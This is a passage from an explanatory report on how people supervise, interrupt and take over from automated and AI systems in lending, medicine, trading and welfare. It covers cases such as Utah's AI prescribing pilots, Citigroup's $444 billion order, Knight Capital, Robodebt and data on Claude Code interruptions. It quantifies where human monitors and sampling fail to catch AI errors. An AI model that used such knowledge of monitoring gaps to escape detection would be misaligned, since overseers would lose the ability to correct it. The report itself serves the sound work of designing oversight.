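3. **Put a cost on each kind of error, allowing for how often someone will reverse it.** Suppose a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong override if it stands, but only as much harm as a wrong override if the applicant appeals and wins. If 30% of wrongly refused applicants do so, the average is 7.3 times. A right of appeal that nobody uses leaves the figure at ten.

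4. **Compare the AI's error rate with the break-even rate.** With a cost of 7.3, reviewing a group of applications is worthwhile if the AI gets more than about 1.1% of them wrong. The bank should therefore automate the 800 confident applications, where the rate is 1%, and send the 200 uncertain ones to an officer. With a cost of ten, the break-even rate is 0.8% and the confident applications would go to the officer too, unless the small benefit isn't worth the officer's time.

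5. **Look for a cheaper check when the answer is close.** The bank could have an officer review only the largest of the confident loans. A hospital could follow the Swedish example and go from two readers to one.

The bank has to repeat the calculation when the AI, the staff or the mix of applicants changes. In this example, a rise in the AI's error rate on confident applications from 1% to 1.2% would reverse the decision to automate them. That is about two extra errors in 800 applications, and the bank would have to check many thousands of automated decisions to detect the change reliably.

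## Supervising a system that acts without case-by-case approval

Once the bank automates the 800 decisions its AI rates as high-confidence, the officer who used to review those applications supervises the system instead, and has to find wrong decisions through live alerts, sampled cases or summary figures.

| Source | What reaches the supervisor | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
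| Live alerts | Single events that meet a condition set in advance | Failures somebody anticipated, such as an outage or a loan far larger than the applicant's income | Errors that meet none of the conditions |
| Sampled cases | Complete files, picked at random | Any error that shows in a file, if it is common enough | Rare errors, and patterns across files |
| Summary figures | Counts and rates, by week or by group | Sudden changes, and differences between groups | A single wrong decision, however serious |

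Alerts are most useful for stopping or reversing single decisions, while summary figures are most useful for correcting the system itself. Few loan officers, for example, can retrain a model, so a supervisor who notices a pattern of errors also needs a way to reach someone who can.

### Why people watch reliable systems badly

The simplest form of supervision is to have someone watch the system work. After wartime radar operators missed signals late in their shifts, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long people can stay attentive. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to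 28% in each later half hour.

Mackworth's watchers had only one task, but the volunteers in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) had several. They steered and managed fuel at a simulated flight console while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. The first group caught about 33% of the failures and the second about 82%. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all of them. The volunteers could therefore see the failures, but constant reliability led them to focus on the other tasks.

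People looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggested that rarity affects people's readiness to report a target more than their ability to distinguish targets from other items.

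The effect also appears among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' normal workload over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 X-rays as a separate set, half with cancer, they missed 12%.

Mackworth's result probably applies least of the three to supervising AI, because a double jump is over in a second, while a loan file stays on the screen until the officer closes it. The other two apply better, because a supervisor usually has other duties and an AI worth using makes few errors.

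Most recent experiments with AI have studied reviewers, so there is little direct evidence about supervisors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applicants with advice from an AI. Recruiters given a more accurate AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those given a worse one. This resembles the complacency of people monitoring automated flight systems, although these recruiters still decided every case.

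Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a supervisor's job in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't show which approach catches more errors. It does suggest that people who move from doing a task to supervising it may keep reviewing case by case unless someone gives them a different method.

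American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. It was the most common answer, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. The survey measures concern rather than missed errors. Leigh Coney, a consultant, advises banks to rotate the work between teams and bring in outsiders who haven't grown used to the system. Planting errors on purpose may also help, since people at the flight console did much better when the automation was noticeably unreliable at times.

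### Why most alerts are false

With alerts, the supervisor doesn't have to watch everything. But when real problems are rare, most alerts are false, as with the traffic light for doubtful outputs.

Take a system that handles 100,000 cases, of which 100, or one in 1,000, have a real problem. The alarm has a sensitivity of 90%, so it goes off for 90 of those cases. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent for 95% of the other 99,900 and goes off for the remaining 4,995. The supervisor receives 5,085 alerts, and about one in 57 is real. This share is the alarm's precision. If p is the share of cases with a problem, the formula is

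precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

At ten minutes per alert, the supervisor would spend more than nine hours finding each real problem. Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising sensitivity to 100%, which would still leave only one real alert in every 51.

| Specificity | Alerts per 100,000 cases | Real problems among them | Share of alerts that are real |
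|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,085 | 90 | 1 in 57 |
| 99% | 1,089 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 190 | 90 | about 1 in 2 |

An organisation can also put a second automatic check behind the first. If the second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it passes on 81 real alerts and about 250 false ones, so about one in four is real. It also rejects nine real alerts, so nine more problems are missed. The gain is smaller if both checks flag the same harmless oddities.

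Banks review many money-laundering alerts for each report they file. The Bank Policy Institute, a US trade group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. That probably understates the alerts' value, because one report can cover several alerts and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The survey is several years old, but estimates circulating in the industry still usually put the share of false alerts at 90 to 95%.

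A much worse alarm can still have better precision if the condition it detects is more common. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gave warnings in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity, 83% specificity). Even so, about one warning in eight was real, because about 7% of the stays involved sepsis, 70 times the rate in the example above. Epic has since redesigned the model.

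A supervisor who dismisses 56 of every 57 alerts may be doing the job perfectly, so the organisation has to check how many of the dismissed alerts were real. Nanji and colleagues (2018) made a similar check in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*. Hospital staff overrode about 73% of warnings about medicines, and reviewers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. By that reckoning, staff wrongly dismissed nearly three in ten of all the warnings.

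A supervisor used to false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, as Citigroup's monitoring staff were slow to escalate alerts during its mistaken trade in 2022.

### How many cases to sample

Random samples can reveal errors that trigger no alert. If a share p of decisions are wrong and the supervisor checks n of them, the chance that a given file is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

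1 − (1 − p)^n

| AI's error rate | Chance of seeing an error in 50 files | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

An officer who checks 50 of the bank's automated decisions will probably find nothing wrong even if the AI gets 1% of all its decisions wrong, so a clean sample does not show that the AI is nearly perfect. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n files rules out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which for 50 files is 6%. Finding one error in 50 files is also compatible with a wide range of true error rates, from less than 0.1% to more than 10%.

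The formula assumes that the supervisor recognises every error in the sample. If the officer catches only 60% of them, he or she needs 498 files instead of 299 for the same 95% chance. The catch rate may fall further over the weeks, because errors are as rare in a random sample as in ordinary work.

### What summary figures add

Summary figures can reveal a technical fault as well as unequal treatment of men and women. In a hypothetical hospital group, an AI clears normal X-rays by itself and flags about 10% for a radiologist. One clinic installs a new scanner, and the AI reads its images badly. The clinic sends 500 of the group's 10,000 X-rays that month, and the AI flags 20 of them instead of the expected 50, wrongly clearing 30 patients.

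No alert goes off, because the AI is confident about these scans. A random sample of 50 cleared scans would include one of the 30 only about 15% of the time, and a radiologist who found it would see a missed fracture without seeing that the AI and a scanner were poorly matched. The overall share of flagged scans falls only from 10% to 9.7%, which is within normal monthly variation.

The AI flagged 4% of the new scanner's images and 10% of the others, a gap more than four times its standard error. The clinic may have healthier patients, so the gap doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it is a reason for the supervisor to check this scanner's images. A sample of 50 scans that the AI cleared from this scanner alone has a better than 95% chance of including one it should have flagged.

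The supervisor has to choose in advance which groups to compare, since figures by age or sex might not show a fault in one scanner. But if a hospital network compares 100 scanners each month and investigates every gap of more than two standard errors, it will investigate about five working scanners a month. It can use a stricter threshold or wait to see whether a gap persists, though waiting leaves more patients at risk.

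### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In a Utah pilot, physicians move from reviewing an AI to supervising it. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began offering prescriptions written by its AI to adults with mild to moderate acne. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face and their medical history, then picks from eight creams and gels. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

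*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two physicians check each prescription in the first stage and that the final sample must cover at least 10% of cases. HealthDay describes the final check as monthly.

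According to Holland & Knight, the company can advance after the 100th patient only if the AI's prescriptions have matched the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are cases where it should send an ineligible patient to a physician. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions.

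These tests are less strict than they sound because each covers only 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Over 100 prescriptions, an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass the 95% test about 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time.

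The hard-stop test is even weaker. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, an AI that misses one in five such patients would have a 33% chance of catching all five. If the second stage includes another 20 such patients, its chance of catching all 20 is about 1%, but by then the AI is issuing prescriptions before a physician sees them.

Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, has to pass a longer test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires clinicians to check its first 250 renewals before they are issued, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then random samples each month. Clinicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of renewals in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. If clinicians find no errors, the sampling formula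 gives the error rates that can be ruled out with 95% confidence, counting one prescription per patient.

| Pilot | Checked beforehand | Checked afterwards | Ruled out after the first stage | Ruled out after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (acne) | 100 | 400 | Above 3% | Above 0.6% |
| Legion (psychiatric renewals) | 250 | 1,000 | Above 1.2% | Above 0.24% |

Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing Nolla's pilot, is also the company's chief medical advisor. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews as a safeguard.

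Results from an older pilot show why the first stage is worth having. Doctronic's AI has processed requests to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. After about three months, physicians were still authorising every request and the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals, so in six or seven of every 100 requests the AI would have made a renewal that the physician did not endorse. In the early reports, Doctronic rated the risk from such disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Physicians also agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals, which makes the referrals far more reliable than a typical money-laundering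 alert.

In Nolla's final stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample, so each wrong prescription has a one-in-ten chance of being seen. On average, the first one the physician sees will be the tenth wrong prescription the AI has issued. The AI must issue about 30 wrong prescriptions for the physician to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If its error rate is 1%, that takes about 3,000 prescriptions, of which the physician reads 300. Sampling monthly instead of weekly wouldn't change these numbers, but the physician would learn of an error up to three weeks later.

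For acne creams, that may be acceptable. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients will notice themselves. Patients have weekly check-ins and can message a physician, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. The company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

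Complaints are less likely to reveal a missed hard stop. A pregnant patient who should not have received a cream may feel well and have no reason to contact anyone. Nolla could have physicians check every patient whose answers come close to an exclusion and take the 10% sample from the rest. That would still miss a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant, but a physician who read every file might miss her too.

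## Interrupting a system in time to limit harm

When a physician finds a wrong prescription in Nolla's weekly sample, the next patient is still at risk, because the AI will go on prescribing until someone stops it. Harm can build up while someone notices the problem, decides that it justifies a stop, halts the system and brings the work to a safe state, in which no faulty action is still under way.

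### How delay turns into loss

If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate r, the total loss is

L = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄) + U

where t₁ to t₄ are the times taken to notice, decide, halt and reach a safe state. U is the extra harm that nobody can undo afterwards.

Suppose a software update makes the bank's AI wrongly refuse 40 applicants an hour, and each refusal costs the bank $50 to correct. Complaints take five hours to reach a supervisor, and a manager takes two more to approve a stop. Engineers need half an hour to switch the AI off and another half hour to recall the letters still going out. In those eight hours the AI wrongly refuses 320 people, which costs the bank $16,000 to correct. By then 20 of them have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms and lost $1,000 each, so U is $20,000 and the total loss is $36,000.

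A button that stopped the AI instantly would save half an hour, or $1,000. An alert that cut the time taken to notice the problem from five hours to one would save $8,000, and U would probably fall too, because fewer applicants would have had time to borrow elsewhere. An organisation should therefore find its longest delay before paying for a faster stop button.

### Four ways to limit the harm

| Method | Effect on the loss | What it depends on | Main cost |
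|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Shortens the time to halt | A person who has noticed the problem and decided to act | Good actions stop too |
| Delay before actions take effect | Prevents harm until the delay runs out | A check on the actions while they wait | Every correct action is late |
| Automatic limit | Removes the time to notice and decide, for one kind of fault | A limit that someone set in advance at the right level | Some legitimate actions fail |
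| Withdrawal of the whole system | Ends the harm even if nobody knows the cause | Authority to withdraw it, and some other way to do the work | The organisation loses the system's benefits |

If every action waits for a time D, and a stop cancels all the waiting actions, harm builds up only for the part of the total delay that exceeds D. A bank that held refusal letters for 24 hours could cancel all 320 of the wrong ones. But it would receive no complaints during those 24 hours, and the supervisor learned of the fault from complaints. Holding decisions therefore helps only if someone, or another program, examines them while they wait.

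An automatic limit can be a soft block, like the red alerts at Penda's clinics, or a hard block, which the user cannot override. A hard block works even if nobody is paying attention, but it also stops the rare legitimate action that breaks the limit.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a typing error by a Citigroup trader in London tested all these defences. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank's London business a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events almost minute by minute. The case shows what happens when people have minutes to stop an automated system, but not how well they catch an AI's errors, because the mistake was human and the trading algorithm followed its instructions.

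The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The usual tool for building such orders was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order into the order system by hand and entered 58 million in the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the order worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total. The price feed for that field was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so it showed −58,000,000. The trader took this as confirmation.

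At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks had produced 65 of the warnings and soft blocks the rest. The trader could cancel everything or dismiss all the soft warnings at once, and dismissed them without scrolling down. One soft warning was about the order's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the price data was missing.

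A second pop-up then displayed the order's total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it. The regulators rightly criticised the design of the first pop-up, but a clearer list of warnings might not have been enough, because the trader had also accepted the displayed total.

The table shows where the $444 billion went.

| What stopped the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
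|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets, on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Nothing (sold before the stop) | – | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped 94% of the order by value. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended.

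The algorithm's ordinary design also helped. It was meant to spread the sale over the whole day, so it held back most of each order. This worked like a delay before actions take effect, and the trader could still cancel $24.6 billion of orders.

The supervisors played no part in the stop. The desk that normally watched the bank's own trades was on planned leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a team that usually watched clients' orders. Within six seconds of the start of trading, that team's screen showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team passed none of them on. As share prices fell, it phoned trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

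A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. This team emailed the first team at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader was also the interrupter. At 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, the trader noticed a large, fast-growing position in European shares that should not have been there. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

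Trading had lasted just under 14 minutes. The trader took more than ten minutes to notice the error, then about three and a half to find it and cancel the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, and an index of European shares briefly fell just over 4%. If the trader had not happened to look and sales had continued at the same average pace, they would have reached about $3.5 billion by the time of the unanswered email.

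### Limits that were missing or out of date

A hard block on the order's total value would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. It did so 11 days after the error. It also cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

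Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and did not review it again until after the error. At 15% it suspended only eight of the orders. The FCA concluded that at 5% it would have suspended more and reduced the sales.

The warnings had also become much less effective before that morning. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors reported the same year that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks.

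In an earlier case described by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the main delay came after the problem was noticed. At 14:27 one day in May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one stock. A software change had accidentally switched off the check for duplicate orders, so the bank's own monitors had received no alert. An IT team got the trading desk's approval and had cancelled the order by 14:45.

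The system had produced 1,066,493 orders by then. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them, or three in five, came after the exchange had noticed. An IT team with authority to stop an obvious runaway order without asking for approval could have prevented some of them.

### Knight Capital and the rules for trading

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost money about three times as fast. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a software update for a new trading programme. A technician copied the update to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched that old code on.

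When trading began on August 1, 2012, the old code kept sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute.

Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

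Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as the market opened, so staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse by causing those servers to run the old code as well.

Knight had no procedure that told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. If they had disconnected it after five minutes and looked for the cause afterwards, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate. Disconnecting the system would also have cost Knight some ordinary business, but far less than $10 million a minute.

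An automatic limit could have acted even faster. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second, before anyone could have reacted.

US rules already required such a connection. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight, the first firm penalised under the rule, paid $12 million (SEC, 2013).

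European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders. The firms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU.

A kill function cancels orders but can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held every share it bought before someone used one. A kill function shortens the time it takes to halt trading once someone decides to, while pre-trade limits restrict the orders that go out before anyone has noticed the problem and made that decision.

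### Michigan's sepsis alerts

Hospitals and public agencies rarely lose millions in a minute, and their longest delay in stopping a system is often in reaching someone who can order the stop. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared the number of alerts at Michigan and elsewhere in a week about three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and a week about three weeks after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

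Across all the hospitals, most of this rise came around the third week, so Michigan seems to have acted soon after the alerts became a serious burden.

The researchers did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. The pause could still have been sensible, because even accurate alerts can hinder staff who have no time to respond.

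According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, nurses had evidence of a problem with a model, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI had the authority to act on it. This worked because anyone on a ward can tell that alerts have become more frequent. Nurses would have had more trouble discovering that the same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases because, as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a population. A committee that waits for complaints will therefore hear about excessive alerts long before it hears about missed cases.

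The stop was also easy to carry out. The model only gave warnings, so doctors and nurses could go on treating patients without it.

### Robodebt

Australia took years to stop its Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The scheme reclaimed welfare payments through a simple automated calculation, with no AI in the modern sense. The calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight.

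Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation would spread that income evenly, at A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those on benefits, so the person would appear to owe money.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government took people out of the process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it had previously raised in a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

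Recipients had to disprove their debts themselves. They often had the evidence, such as old payslips, but each knew only about their own case. A successful appeal could correct one person's debt without stopping notices to others. Tribunals rejected the averaging method in numerous appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, yet the scheme continued.

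A committee of the Australian Senate recommended pausing the scheme in June 2017, but it could not order a pause and the government declined. Unless a court intervened, only the government that had introduced the scheme could withdraw it. In November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The same month, the Federal Court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaging income was not enough to establish a debt.

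Public criticism of Robodebt was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator APRA's summary of the official inquiry. The system was stopped almost three years later, and nearly all of that time was taken up by deciding whether to stop it.

*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government later set up the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. If the victims were spread evenly over the scheme's life, about 280,000 of them came after the Senate committee recommended a pause. The true figure could be quite different because the pace varied. At 20,000 notices a week, the scheme would have sent 500,000 in less than six months.

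In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. Repayment could not undo all the harm. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

An agency could shorten this kind of delay by setting an error limit before it launches a system. For example, it could suspend new notices automatically if independent reviewers found that more than 5% of a random sample were wrong. The sampling would combine evidence otherwise scattered among thousands of people, and the automatic suspension would mean officials didn't have to admit a mistake before the notices stopped.

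### How people interrupt coding agents

Much of the recent data on interruptions comes from software development. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running code, can approve its actions one by one, let it work without approval, or interrupt it midway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how users' habits change with experience.

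| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. For interruptions, the newer users had about ten sessions.

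Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users review each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they want to redirect it, moving from reviewing towards supervising and interrupting. This interpretation is reasonable, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

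The figures do not show whether experienced users catch more errors, because nobody counted the errors the agent made or the ones users missed. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so moving to automatic approval could raise the number of interruptions even if users catch the same number of errors or fewer.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These shares are approximate because Claude sorted the interruptions into categories.

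The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This can save the time a person would need to notice a problem, but only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain.

The results may not carry over to medicine, finance or law. Programmers can test code before they use it and can usually restore an earlier version, so U is often small. A patient can't undo taking a drug, and a bank may not be able to recover a mistaken payment. Programmers are also better able than most people to understand what the agent is doing.

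A later experiment measured how many errors people caught, though they were reviewing actions rather than interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for approval, and rejected it in 13.6% of cases. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

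An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised this to 89.6%, because they caught only six commands that the check missed. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check would wrongly block safe ones.

Anthropic has since turned the check on by default for most individual and team users. It automatically blocks individual actions, and the agent usually then looks for a safer way to continue. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

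## Taking over after a stop and keeping the skill to do so

Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts easily because doctors and nurses were still treating the patients themselves. If a bank switches off the AI that decides its loans, people have to take over the waiting applications. They need to know where each case stands and how to decide it, and there must be enough of them to keep up.

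### Staffing the fallback

Suppose a bank's AI handles 1,000 applications a day, each officer can decide 40 a day without it, and five officers are on duty. If the AI stops, the officers clear 200 applications a day and the other 800 wait. After three days, 2,400 applications are waiting. The bank would need 25 officers to keep up.

The queue remains when the AI comes back. If the AI can handle only the 1,000 new applications that arrive each day, the five officers need 12 days to clear the backlog from a three-day stop. If the fault went unnoticed for two days before the stop, they may also have to recheck 2,000 past decisions, which would take another ten days at the same pace.

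People also work more slowly when they don't know what has already been done on a case. When the AI stops, it may have approved some loans without paying out the money, or refused some applicants without sending the letter. An officer who decides 40 applications in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each. If checking what the AI did adds three minutes per case, each officer decides only 32 a day, and 840 applications wait instead of 800. A log of completed steps that officers can read while the AI is off would avoid most of this delay.

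Few banks would pay 20 extra officers to stand by in case the AI is stopped. It is cheaper to decide the most urgent cases first. If a delay would seriously harm 150 of each day's applicants, five officers can handle all of them. If it would seriously harm 300, 100 of them will have to wait even if the bank sorts the queue perfectly, so the bank also needs trained staff it can borrow from other departments or a simpler system to fall back on.

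The bank should work out these numbers before it launches the AI, because whoever can stop the AI will need them. The faulty update in the earlier example wrongly refused 320 people in an eight-hour day. Stopping the AI for that day delays 800 decisions, so stopping is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a delay.

### Bainbridge's argument

Extra staff are little help if they have forgotten how to do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to cause this loss of skill. The paper is about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed.

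Operators need practice to stay ready to take over, and automation removes it. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long time of only watching, may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators need practice and feedback to acquire that knowledge in the first place, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Yet takeovers usually happen after something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than in normal running.

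Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn this. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

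This argument was not based on an experiment, and later evidence supports only part of it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Reviewing loans or diagnoses is almost entirely thinking, so the hand-flying result gives banks and hospitals little reassurance.

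### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people's level of control over decisions affects their awareness of the current state. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and some kept more control over the decisions than others. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

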